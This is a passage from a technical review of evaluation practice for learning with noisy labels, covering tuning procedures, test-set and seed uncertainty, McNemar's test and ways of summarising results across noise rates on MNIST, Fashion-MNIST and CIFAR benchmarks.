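1. At 40% noise, they tried 15 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each loss, separately for symmetric and asymmetric noise. The loss's own settings stayed at fixed values, taken from the original papers for the existing losses.
2. They kept the best combination and searched the loss's own settings again for every noise rate and type. Losses with one such setting got five trials each time and losses with several got six.

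They then trained on the full training set with five seeds. If they ran each trial once, the search took about 500 runs per dataset, and the final results another 280.

An appendix repeats the comparison with a simpler tuning procedure, closer to common practice. All losses shared the learning rate and weight decay that worked best for cross-entropy at 40% symmetric noise. Each loss's settings were chosen at that rate and kept for all other noise rates and types. The validation labels were noisy. The table gives test accuracy (%) under symmetric noise, with "shared" for the simpler procedure and "tuned" for the full search.

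| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40%: shared | Tuned | CIFAR-10, 80%: shared | Tuned | CIFAR-100, 80%: shared | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.3 | 87.7 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| SCE | 91.0 | 92.7 | 41.0 | 80.7 | 13.3 | 26.8 |
| Zhang and Sabuncu's loss | 91.5 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 79.2 | 12.4 | 49.7 |
| NCE+RCE | 90.3 | 92.0 | 34.5 | 77.9 | 5.6 | 31.6 |
| JS | 91.6 | 93.0 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 27.8 | 45.1 |
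| GJS | 94.1 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 13.0 | 44.5 |

At 40% noise, where the shared settings were chosen, the full search changed accuracy by less than two points for the losses in the table. At 80% noise, it changed their ranking. On CIFAR-10, GJS led Zhang and Sabuncu's loss by almost 15 points and SCE by 36 with shared settings, but with the full search it was level with Zhang and Sabuncu's loss and 1.6 points behind SCE. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu's loss gained 37 points of accuracy from the full search and moved from fourth of the six losses to first.

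Cross-entropy had the same settings for symmetric noise in both procedures, yet its CIFAR-10 scores still differ by 0.4 points at 40% noise and by 1.2 points at 80%. This is ordinary variation between runs, and it is far too small to explain differences of 15 to 40 points. But three things changed at once (the shared learning rate and weight decay, the single setting for all rates, and the noisy validation labels), so the experiment cannot show which of them hurt the competitors most.

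The chosen values suggest that the first two mattered. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the best learning rate was 0.1 for GJS, 0.05 for cross-entropy and 0.005 for NCE+RCE, a 20-fold range. For Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, the selected q was 0.7 at 20% to 60% symmetric noise, 0.9 at 80%, and 0.1 for asymmetric noise, which makes the loss close to cross-entropy.

Englesson and Azizpour report that their cross-entropy baseline also beat those in earlier papers, which they attribute mainly to the search. Its accuracy of 66.5% on CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise is far above the 26.1% that *DivideMix* reported for the last epochs of its baseline at the same nominal rate. But they also used strong data augmentation, which may explain much of the difference between the baselines. On CIFAR-100 at 40% symmetric noise, removing the strongest parts of the augmentation lowered the accuracy of Zhang and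 Sabuncu's loss on the validation images from 70.8% to 58.0%.

Training length mattered just as much for some losses. Halving it from 400 to 200 epochs at the same noise lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for NCE+RCE and 1.9 for GJS. Choosing the shorter schedule to suit GJS, the faster of the two, would therefore have doubled its lead from 6.3 points to 12.9.

The full search did not always find the best settings. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, GJS scored higher with the shared settings than with those the search chose. The search ranges included the shared learning rate, weight decay and loss setting, but the two-stage search never tried all three together. At 80% noise, the accuracy of Bootstrapping, an older loss that mixes the label with the network's own prediction, fell from 32.9% to 17.0% after the full search.

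### Choosing settings from noisy labels only

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested whether noisy labels are enough for tuning methods that learn from crowds. In this setting, several known workers may label the same item, and methods try to estimate how reliable each worker is. Their table of 15 earlier studies in the field lists nine that did no systematic tuning, only two that tuned every method on every dataset, and none that tuned on noisy labels.

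Their benchmark has 13 methods and 35 datasets, but the datasets are seven variants each of five collections of music, pictures and text. The variants differ in which of the workers' labels they keep, for example one random label per item or the worst one. The training sets have between 700 and 10,484 items, about the size of the small subsets in this field. For each method and dataset they tried 50 settings with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the validation split, for a total of about 114,000 training runs. This was feasible because they trained only small networks, on top of frozen pretrained ones for the pictures and part of the text.

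They compared several rules for picking the winning setting. Some used only the noisy labels, for instance by scoring predictions against the workers' majority vote or by giving more weight to workers whom the method considered reliable. Others used true labels, or did no search and kept default values. The findings were:

- Default settings did poorly for every method. This includes defaults adapted to each dataset by tuning an ordinary classifier on the true labels, which all the methods then shared.
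- Choosing with true labels was best overall, but the rules that used only noisy labels came fairly close. The most robust of them averaged the rankings from several noisy criteria.
- Scoring against the plain majority vote was worse than that average but still much better than using defaults.

The majority-vote result is the most relevant to MNIST or CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, where each image has one label and no known worker. The majority vote is then that single label, so the rule becomes ordinary accuracy on the noisy validation labels. The earlier section on validation splits explains when this accuracy can mislead.

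The selection rule also changed the order of the methods. On one version of the Reuters news collection, crowd-layer ranked first with default settings but fifth after tuning on clean labels, while MaDL rose from ninth to first. Across all the datasets, however, three methods did well under every rule, and majority voting was consistently the worst.

### Fixed settings or a search for each method

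The usual argument for using the same setting at every noise rate is that nobody knows the noise rate of a real dataset. A method that needs q = 0.9 at one rate and q = 0.1 at another is less useful than one that works with the same value everywhere, and tuning q separately at each rate hides that weakness.

The argument for tuning is that fixed settings usually favor some methods over others. Researchers usually tune their own method on the benchmark they report, but run competing methods with values developed for other networks and schedules. Englesson and Azizpour point out that even a shared learning rate is questionable when losses produce updates of different sizes. In their appendix, they gave all the losses the learning rate that suited cross-entropy, and several competitors collapsed at 80% noise.

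A user can tune without knowing the noise rate, because a noisy validation split comes from the same dataset and has the same noise. Herde and colleagues tuned successfully in this way on 35 datasets. A separate search at each noise rate is therefore realistic as long as it uses only noisy labels. Under heavy noise in a small subset, however, the validation scores may be too imprecise to separate the candidate settings.

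For a small study, the fairest practical procedure is probably to give every method, including the baseline, the same number of search runs at each noise rate and select the best settings on a noisy validation split. The baseline's runs should search over the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. Running the selected settings at the other noise rates as well would show how much each method depends on retuning.

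## Test-set size, random seeds and the uncertainty of a difference

If a baseline scores 90% and a noise-tolerant method scores 91%, the order might reverse on different test images or with different training seeds. These two sources of error need separate treatment because extra training runs cannot make up for a small test set, and the "±" figure in papers usually covers only variation between runs.

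### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

If a single trained network would classify a fraction a of all images of this kind correctly, its score on a randomly chosen test image is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. This score has variance a(1 − a). The average over n independent images has variance a(1 − a)/n, so the measured accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(a(1 − a)/n).

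Three classes of Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 come with 3,000 test images. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/3,000), or 0.55 percentage points. If two measurements are independent, their variances add, so the difference between two methods near 90% has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.77 points. By the usual 95% criterion a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, here about 1.5 points. The same calculation for other cases gives:

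| Accuracy | Test images | Standard error (points) | Difference needed if independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 0.89 | 2.5 |

Heavy label noise lowers accuracy and also makes its measurement less precise, because scores near 60% vary more than scores near 90%. On MNIST, an easy way to improve precision is to add the 50,000 reconstructed digits from *Cold Case* to the standard test set, which would reduce the standard error at 99% accuracy from 0.10 to 0.04 percentage points.

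The formula assumes that the test images are independent, which is not quite true of MNIST. According to *Cold Case*, only 48 people wrote the second half of the test set, and a classifier tends to get digits in the same handwriting right or wrong together. The effect is probably small, because the digits in that half are very clean and account for few of the errors.

### Two methods on the same images

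The 1.5-point requirement is usually too strict because both methods are tested on the same images. Some images, such as a shirt that looks like a coat, are hard for any network. A test set that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

As with a validation split, only the images on which the two networks disagree show which is better. Here are invented counts for 3,000 test images:

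| | Method right | Method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 2,630 | 70 |
| Baseline wrong | 100 | 200 |

The baseline makes 300 errors (90% accuracy) and the method makes 270 (91%). On 170 images, exactly one of them is correct. If the two networks were equally accurate, we would expect each to be the correct one on about 85 of these images. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the statistic as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of images that only the baseline and only the method classify correctly, and the −1 corrects for the counts being whole numbers. The difference in accuracy is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

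Here the statistic is 29²/170, or 4.95, so the one-point difference is significant. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have required a gap of about 1.5 points. This test can detect a smaller difference because the networks share 200 errors. If they shared only 100 and their accuracies stayed the same, the disagreements would split 200 to 170 and the statistic would fall to 2.3. A reader therefore can't run the test from the two accuracies alone, and needs the paper to report the disagreements or publish the predictions.

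The advantage of a paired test is larger still when accuracy is high. *Cold Case* gives an example with 10,000 digits, on which two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors. The first classifier alone is wrong on 40 digits and the second alone on 10, so McNemar's statistic is 16.8. If the two scores were treated as independent, the same difference of 0.3 percentage points would be about 1.6 standard errors and would not count as significant.

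The paper adds that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. This holds only if the two classifiers disagree on at most five digits, and the paper's normal approximation is poor for such small counts. With four disagreements, there is a 1 in 16 probability that all four go against a given classifier by chance. McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 only with at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

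Pairing may also explain why decades of reuse have done little to distort MNIST's ranking of classifiers. A small convolutional network had an error of 0.82% on the standard test digits and 1.08% on the 50,000 reconstructed ones, so the standard set slightly understates its error. But the ranking of the classifiers stayed broadly the same.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks rather than two training methods. Dietterich warns that it ignores variation from the choice of training set and from randomness in training. Of the five tests he compared, it was still the only one he recommended for algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once. For algorithms that can run ten times, he preferred a test that splits the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other. In a small label-noise experiment, halving the training set would make the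 noise harder to overcome.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The "clean" test labels contain some errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not Fashion-MNIST. Their algorithm used a network's predictions to flag suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each flagged image from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

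On MNIST, 15 of the 100 flagged labels, or 0.15% of the test set, failed this check. For ten of them, most workers chose the digit that the algorithm had suggested. For the other five, the workers rejected both digits or could not agree. CIFAR-10 had 54 labels that failed, or 0.54% of its test set. The workers saw only flagged images, so the real totals may be higher.

Fifteen wrong labels in MNIST's 10,000-image test set can change a score by at most 0.15 points, and they change the difference between two methods only if the methods disagree on those digits. They hardly matter for a network with 97% accuracy, which makes 300 errors, but a network with 99.8% accuracy makes only 20, and most of these could be mislabeled digits that it classified correctly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that the best MNIST models get all but a few odd test digits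 right. The label errors therefore matter mainly for strong networks under light noise, where the published differences are also smallest.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks tended to match the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. They calculate that on CIFAR-10 the smaller network VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 5%, which is about ten times the rate they found.

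### What changes from run to run

Even with the same test images, a second training run gives a different score. A seed may control any of these random choices:

- the initial weights of the network;
- the order of the training images and their random augmentation;
- the images that enter a small subset;
- the images held out for validation;
- the noise draw.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much test accuracy varies between runs on clean data by training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

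Very little of this variation reflected better or worse networks. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on one half. Those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. He estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of test images. Picking the best of many seeds therefore mostly picks a lucky result, much as picking the epoch with the best test accuracy does.

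Accuracy varies between runs because they misclassify different borderline images, almost independently. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one test image right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. With independent errors, the standard deviation between runs is √(Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ))/n, where εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i and n is the number of test images. This gives 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

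The binomial standard error at the same accuracy is 0.23 points, which is larger because it also includes the variation from sampling the test images. Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variation between runs, but another test set would contain more or fewer of them. Subtracting the variances (0.23² − 0.145²) leaves a standard error of about 0.18 points, which more seeds cannot reduce.

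A half-point lead in a comparison of single runs may be due to the random seed alone. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 runs on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, in which accuracies around 90.5% were about as common as accuracies around 91.0%.

Jordan's reassuring result applies to long, stable training on clean labels. When he trained for only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and he estimated that 0.52 points of it came from real differences in quality between networks. Removing data augmentation also increased the variation. This lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but it produced 3.5 times as much variance.

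Label noise probably creates real differences between runs as well. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) reports ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.21 points with clean labels, 0.55 with 10% symmetric noise and 1.10 with 25%. Accuracy at 25% noise was 77.7%, a level at which independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.42 points. Each seed also drew new noise, so some training sets may have been harder than others.

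### The relative size of the sources

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They varied one random choice 200 times while fixing the others. To vary the data, they sampled a new training set with replacement from the available examples and tested on examples left out of the sample.

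Changing the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the search for settings 20 times with each of three search methods produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The effects overlap, so adding them up does not give the total variance.

On the classification tasks, the binomial formula predicted the effect of changing the data quite well, which suggests that most of this effect came from the limited number of test examples. Experimenters who use a fixed test set cannot measure this source of variation, however many seeds they run.

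The study did not include random label noise, whose effect should be largest in small subsets, where the actual noise rate varies most from draw to draw. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviews 415 papers and reports that, with few labels, changing only the seed can completely change the ranking of models. Most of those papers concern language models or methods that learn from at most about 50 examples per class, so the finding is most relevant to the smallest image subsets.

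### Why repeats are not independent

If k runs were independent, averaging them would reduce the standard error to σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. But runs usually share data. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the available images have, on average, 80% of their images in common. If the shared images are unusually easy or unusually badly mislabelled, both accuracies shift in the same direction. All the runs also use the same test set, so if it contains too many easy images, every score is too high.

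Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average when each pair of runs has correlation ρ:

**variance of the average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²**

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². With σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.3, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.66 points, compared with 0.45 if the runs were independent. Ten runs reduce it to 0.61, and no number of runs can reduce it below 0.55.

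In their experiments, 100 runs that changed only the initial weights were at best about as precise as two fully independent repeats. When the runs also changed the data, the order of examples and the other random choices in training, 100 of them were as precise as between two and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. These runs all used the same settings and took 21 hours per 100, compared with 1,070 hours when every repeat included its own search for settings.

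The same reasoning applies to McNemar's test. Adding up the disagreements from five seeds on 3,000 test images gives 15,000 comparisons but only 3,000 different images. An image that the baseline consistently gets wrong would count five times, and the result would look far more conclusive than it is.

Correlation between two methods' results within a run reduces the uncertainty of their difference, because the effect of a shared hard subset or noise draw partly cancels. A good design therefore gives both methods the same subset, split and noise draw within each repeat, but changes as much as possible between repeats.

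### What the figure after "±" means

A bare "±" can stand for any of three quantities:

- The **standard deviation** describes how much single runs differ from one another. More runs estimate it better but do not make it smaller.
- The **standard error** describes the uncertainty of the average. For n independent runs it is the standard deviation divided by √n.
- A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of experiments.

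The interval extends by some number of standard errors on each side of the average. That number is 1.96 if the experimenter knows the true standard deviation, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. Student's t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier:

| Runs | Standard errors on each side | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
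| 7 | 2.45 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |

If three runs average 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 87.5% to 92.5%. Five runs with the same standard deviation would give an interval half as wide. Reading "90 ± 1" as a 95% interval overstates its coverage. With three runs, a range of one standard deviation either side of the average contains the true average only 77% of the time, and a range of one standard error does so only 58% of the time.

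Three runs can also agree by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation computed from three runs is less than half its true value 22% of the time, and less than a fifth about 4% of the time. A large table will therefore contain a few figures after the "±" that are very small by chance alone.

### Three runs in current papers

Papers still commonly report results from three runs. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* gives averages and standard deviations over three trials and prints the two highest averages in each column in bold. The table below compares BQF, one of the paper's two new losses, with the best earlier loss in five of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests. The last column is the half-width of a 95% interval for the difference, calculated as if the six runs were independent.

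| Noise | Best earlier loss (%) | BQF (%) | Difference (points) | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 90.33 ± 0.18 | 90.23 ± 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| 40% symmetric | 87.35 ± 0.42 | 87.64 ± 0.12 | +0.29 | 0.70 |
| 60% symmetric | 82.29 ± 0.15 | 82.73 ± 0.21 | +0.44 | 0.41 |
| 80% symmetric | 64.21 ± 1.92 | 64.68 ± 2.05 | +0.47 | 4.5 |
| 40% asymmetric | 79.73 ± 0.44 | 81.10 ± 0.14 | +1.37 | 0.74 |

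BQF is clearly better at 40% asymmetric noise and barely meets the criterion at 60% symmetric noise. In the other three rows, the runs do not show which loss is better. The leads at 60% and 80% symmetric noise are almost equal, but the uncertainty is eleven times as large at 80%. Checking many noise rates also makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance.

At 80% noise, the four best losses all have standard deviations between 1.9 and 2.1 points, possibly because the same noise draws were hard for all four. If so, their scores rose and fell together, and the differences within each trial would be much more precise than 4.5 points. Checking this requires the individual scores, because averages and standard deviations don't show whether the scores moved together.

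Three runs per method are enough to detect a large difference in accuracy. *Step-E* (Du, 2025) tested a method that drops high-loss examples during training on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human workers. With seeds 13, 21 and 42, standard training scored 43.3 ± 0.7% and Step-E scored 50.4 ± 0.9%. The gain is 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 points. Du also reports a marginal gain, from 43.3% to 43.9%, for a competing method that removes suspicious examples once. The interval for that gain is ±1.3 points, so the runs do not establish that the competing method improves accuracy.

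On CIFAR-10N, with one seed, Step-E scored 85.3% and standard training 83.9%. The 1.4-point gap is larger than the test-set error, which is about 1.0 point even if the two scores are treated as independent. But a single seed gives no information about variation between runs. If the standard deviation were 0.7 points, as for standard training on CIFAR-100N, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, and a 1.4-point gap would not be unusual.

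### A difference of 0.44 points over seven seeds

Horváth and colleagues used three seeds for most experiments but seven for two comparisons they wanted to measure precisely. Their method, DR-IS, selects a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images before the main training, and they compared this with a randomly chosen quarter. Three small networks rank all the images by loss, and DR-IS keeps those whose ranks differ most between the networks. A mislabelled image tends to have a high loss in all three, so its rank varies little and DR-IS usually leaves it out.

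They ran both methods with the same seven seeds. For each seed, the two runs shared the noise draw and the initial weights of the main network. The analysis then used only the seven differences, DR-IS minus random selection:

| Training labels | Average difference (points) | Standard deviation of the differences | t | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% wrong | +7.21 | 1.23 | 15.54 | +6.07 to +8.35 |
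| Clean | −0.44 | 0.25 | −4.66 | −0.67 to −0.21 |

For the clean labels, the standard error is 0.25/√7, or about 0.094 points, and t is the average difference divided by the standard error. The table above gives a half-width of 0.92 standard deviations for seven runs, or 0.23 points. The interval excludes zero, so DR-IS does lower accuracy slightly when the labels are clean. With three seeds and the same standard deviation, the half-width would have been 0.62 points, and the drop would have been indistinguishable from chance. With five seeds, it would have been 0.31 points, narrow enough to detect the drop.

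According to the paper, pairing by seed removes the variation the two runs share. The paper's standard deviations suggest that pairing helped only slightly on clean labels and not at all on noisy ones. On clean labels, the two methods had standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.13 points. If they varied independently, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of √(0.26² + 0.13²), or 0.29, and the measured value was 0.25. With 25% wrong labels, independent variation would give 0.98, but the measured value was 1.23. Random selection thus tended to do well on the seeds on which DR-IS did badly, although with only seven seeds this could be chance.

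One reason may be that the shared choices did not matter much. The experiment always relabeled the same images, those with the largest gradients in a separate network, and the seed changed only their new labels. Sharing initial weights may also help little when two networks train on different subsets. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that tiny changes to the starting point of training can grow into ordinary run-to-run variation. Pairing takes no extra compute, but the experimenter should check whether it reduced the spread of the differences.

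These intervals also leave out some sources of variation, such as the seeds of the three small networks that ranked the images, which were the same in all seven runs. Horváth and colleagues retrained these networks for each of three new runs on the noisy labels. DR-IS then scored 81.50 ± 0.81%, close to its earlier 81.86 ± 0.82%, so the ranking networks probably add little uncertainty.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter, since with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend a second condition, that the better method should win at least 75% of repeated comparisons. If both methods vary independently with the same standard deviation, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. The 0.44-point loss on clean labels easily meets this condition. If the differences are normally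 distributed with an average of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.25, random selection would win about 96% of comparisons. The loss is still small in percentage points, and whether it matters depends on how likely the labels are to be wrong.

All seven runs used the same 10,000 test images, so the intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of images. An experimenter who saves the predictions can estimate that uncertainty separately. Each test image gets a value, the share of one method's runs that classified it correctly minus the other method's share. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, and their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of test images, is its standard error from the choice of images. If the standard deviation were 0.2 in the clean-label comparison, this standard error would be 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points,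 about twice the 0.094 points from the seeds. The combined standard error would be about 0.22 points, and a difference of 0.44 points would be borderline significant. With 3,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images alone would be 0.37 points.

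## Comparing methods across several noise rates

Most label-noise papers print a table with a row for each method and a column for each noise rate. Such a table can show which method did better at a given rate, within the uncertainty discussed in the previous section. If one method is clearly ahead in every column, the table also supports a general claim that this method is more robust. Often the methods' ranking changes between columns, and then which method counts as more robust depends on how the reader combines the columns.

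### Two losses that swap places

In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) proposed a family of robust losses and compared it with older ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of the first two datasets, they pooled all 70,000 training and test images and split them at random into seven folds. Each fold served once as a clean test set, while a small fully connected network trained on the other 60,000 images for 250 epochs. The noise was symmetric, and each replacement label was drawn from the other nine classes.

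Their older losses include mean absolute error (MAE) and Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, usually called generalized cross entropy (GCE), with q = 0.7. Average accuracy on MNIST over the seven folds, in per cent:

| Loss | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 97.96 | 97.58 | 97.31 | 96.94 | 96.29 | 95.07 |
| MAE | 97.70 | 97.50 | 97.20 | 96.91 | 96.62 | 95.88 |
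| Difference | +0.26 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.33 | −0.81 |

GCE is ahead up to 30% noise and behind at 40% and 50%. At 10% to 30% noise, it leads by only 21 to 77 images out of 70,000, or 0.03 to 0.11 points. If models trained with the two losses made independent errors, a difference would have to exceed about 0.17 points to be significant. A paired test might detect a smaller difference, but the paper doesn't report how often the models disagree or how much results vary between folds.

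The tables contain an accidental check on chance variation. The rSDNet loss has two settings, β and λ. With β = 0 and λ = −0.7, it equals the GCE loss with q = 0.7, apart from a constant factor and an added constant. Jana and Ghosh trained with the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels such a factor because it rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. The rows for these two losses are therefore, in effect, two runs of one method. On MNIST, their accuracies differ by 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.04 points as noise rises from 20% to 50%.

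The second copy of GCE leads MAE by 0.12 and 0.07 points at 20% and 30% noise, and trails it by 0.43 and 0.85 points at 40% and 50%. The change in ranking is therefore probably real, although there is no second copy of MAE and the two copies of GCE may share folds and noise draws. The two losses are equal for practical purposes up to 30% noise.

A much larger crossing appears on Fashion-MNIST. The row for q = 0.5 comes from rSDNet with β = 0 and λ = −0.5, by the same equivalence:

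| Loss | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (baseline) | 88.9 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| GCE, q = 0.5 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 68.5 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| MAE | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 71.8 |

At 10% noise, q = 0.5 scores 2.0 points higher than q = 0.7, but at 50% noise it scores 14.9 points lower. This is one reason to tune q at each noise rate.

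Chance variation is also less even across noise rates here. The two copies of q = 0.7 agree to within about 0.2 points at four of the five noise rates, but at 30% one scores 85.3% and the other 83.5%. Such variation may be why two of the losses appear to improve when the noise rises from 30% to 40%. A network that never learns one of the ten classes loses up to ten points, and one such failure among seven folds would lower the average by up to 1.4 points.

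### Averages depend on the list of rates

On MNIST, GCE with q = 0.7 is more accurate than MAE at three of the five noise rates, but MAE has the higher average accuracy, 96.82% against 96.64%. This is because the gaps are larger at the two rates where MAE is ahead.

The choice of rates can also decide the winner. These are averages for the two GCE settings on Fashion-MNIST:

| Noise rates included | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | Lead of q = 0.5 |
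|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 88.6 | 86.7 | +1.9 |
| 10% to 30% | 87.4 | 86.3 | +1.2 |
| 10% to 40% | 84.9 | 86.2 | −1.3 |
| 10% to 50% | 81.6 | 85.6 | −4.0 |

An experimenter who tested noise rates only up to 30% would recommend q = 0.5, but testing up to 50% would change the recommendation to q = 0.7. Each recommendation is correct for the range tested. The last two columns are irrelevant to someone who expects 10% to 20% of their labels to be wrong, yet they outweigh the other columns in the five-rate average.

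Averaging accuracy across noise rates makes sense when the weights reflect how often a user will encounter each rate. Equal weights on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% rarely do. Difficulty also doesn't increase evenly with the noise rate, because the margin shrinks as the rate rises. An experimenter who wants a single number is safest choosing the rates and weights before seeing any results.

### Ranks discard the size of the gaps

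Ranking the methods at each noise rate and averaging the ranks keeps a very poor result at one rate from dominating the comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, the average ranks over the five noise rates are 1.4 for q = 0.7, 1.8 for q = 0.5, 3.0 for MAE and 3.8 for cross-entropy.

But q = 0.7 takes first place at 30% noise by only 0.2 points. With the score of its second copy, it would come second there, and the two GCE settings would tie at an average rank of 1.6. Its whole lead in average rank therefore comes from a gap well within chance variation. On MNIST, GCE has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6, but the lower average accuracy, because it leads by negligible margins at three noise rates and trails by larger ones at the other two.

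The same thing happens in *LongReMix* (Cordeiro, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2021), which refines DivideMix by training twice. The first round looks for examples that appear correctly labelled for several epochs in a row, and the second starts afresh with those examples marked as clean. *LongReMix* compares the full method with a version that lacks the second round, in 13 tests on five image sets. The full method's average accuracy is 79.79% and the shorter version's is 79.75%, but their average ranks by best accuracy, 1.46 and 1.92, make the full method look clearly better.

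The full method won eight of the 13 tests, six of them by less than a point. The shorter version won by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, which nearly offset the combined gain from those eight wins in the average. By last accuracy, the two versions tie at an average rank of 1.69. A reader deciding whether the second round is worth doubling the training time would learn more from the 13 individual differences than from either average.

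### Loss ratios

Another common summary compares each method with its own accuracy on clean labels. The relative loss of accuracy is

**(clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy**

In this section, "noisy accuracy" means accuracy on clean test images after training on noisy labels. A method whose accuracy falls from 99% without label noise to 89% with it has a relative loss of 10.1%, while one that falls from 90% to 85% has a relative loss of 5.6%. Judged by relative loss, the second method looks almost twice as robust, although it is less accurate both with and without noise.

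This happens in real tables. At 20% noise on Fashion-MNIST, MAE has a smaller relative loss than GCE with q = 0.7 (0.4% versus 1.2%) but is 7.5 points less accurate. In a more extreme case, from Jana and Ghosh's CIFAR-10 results, one setting of a loss called FCL scored 10.00%, the same as guessing, with clean labels and at every noise rate. Its relative loss is exactly zero, as if it were perfectly robust.

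Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2016), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, proposed the equalized loss of accuracy to deal with this problem:

**equalized loss = (100 − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy**

Lower values are better. The method that falls from 99% to 89% now scores 11/99 = 0.11, and the one that falls from 90% to 85% scores 15/90 = 0.17, so the first method correctly ranks ahead. The formula equals the relative loss plus (100 − clean accuracy)/clean accuracy. The added term penalises a method for errors it makes without noise.

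A method that is more accurate both with and without noise always gets the lower equalized loss, because its numerator is smaller and its denominator larger. On Fashion-MNIST at 20% noise, GCE with q = 0.7 gets 0.15 and MAE gets 0.26. The FCL setting with chance-level accuracy gets 9.0.

The measure does not show which method to choose when the accuracy curves cross. Suppose one method falls from 99% to 85% and another from 90% to 86%. Their equalized losses are 0.152 and 0.156, so the first scores slightly better, although the second is more accurate at that noise rate. Someone who knows that their labels are about that noisy is better off with the second method, and can tell this from the noisy accuracies alone. The equalized loss is more useful to someone who may also train on clean labels. It also applies to only one noise rate at a time, so averaging it over several rates again requires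 deciding which rates to include.

### The ceiling on MNIST

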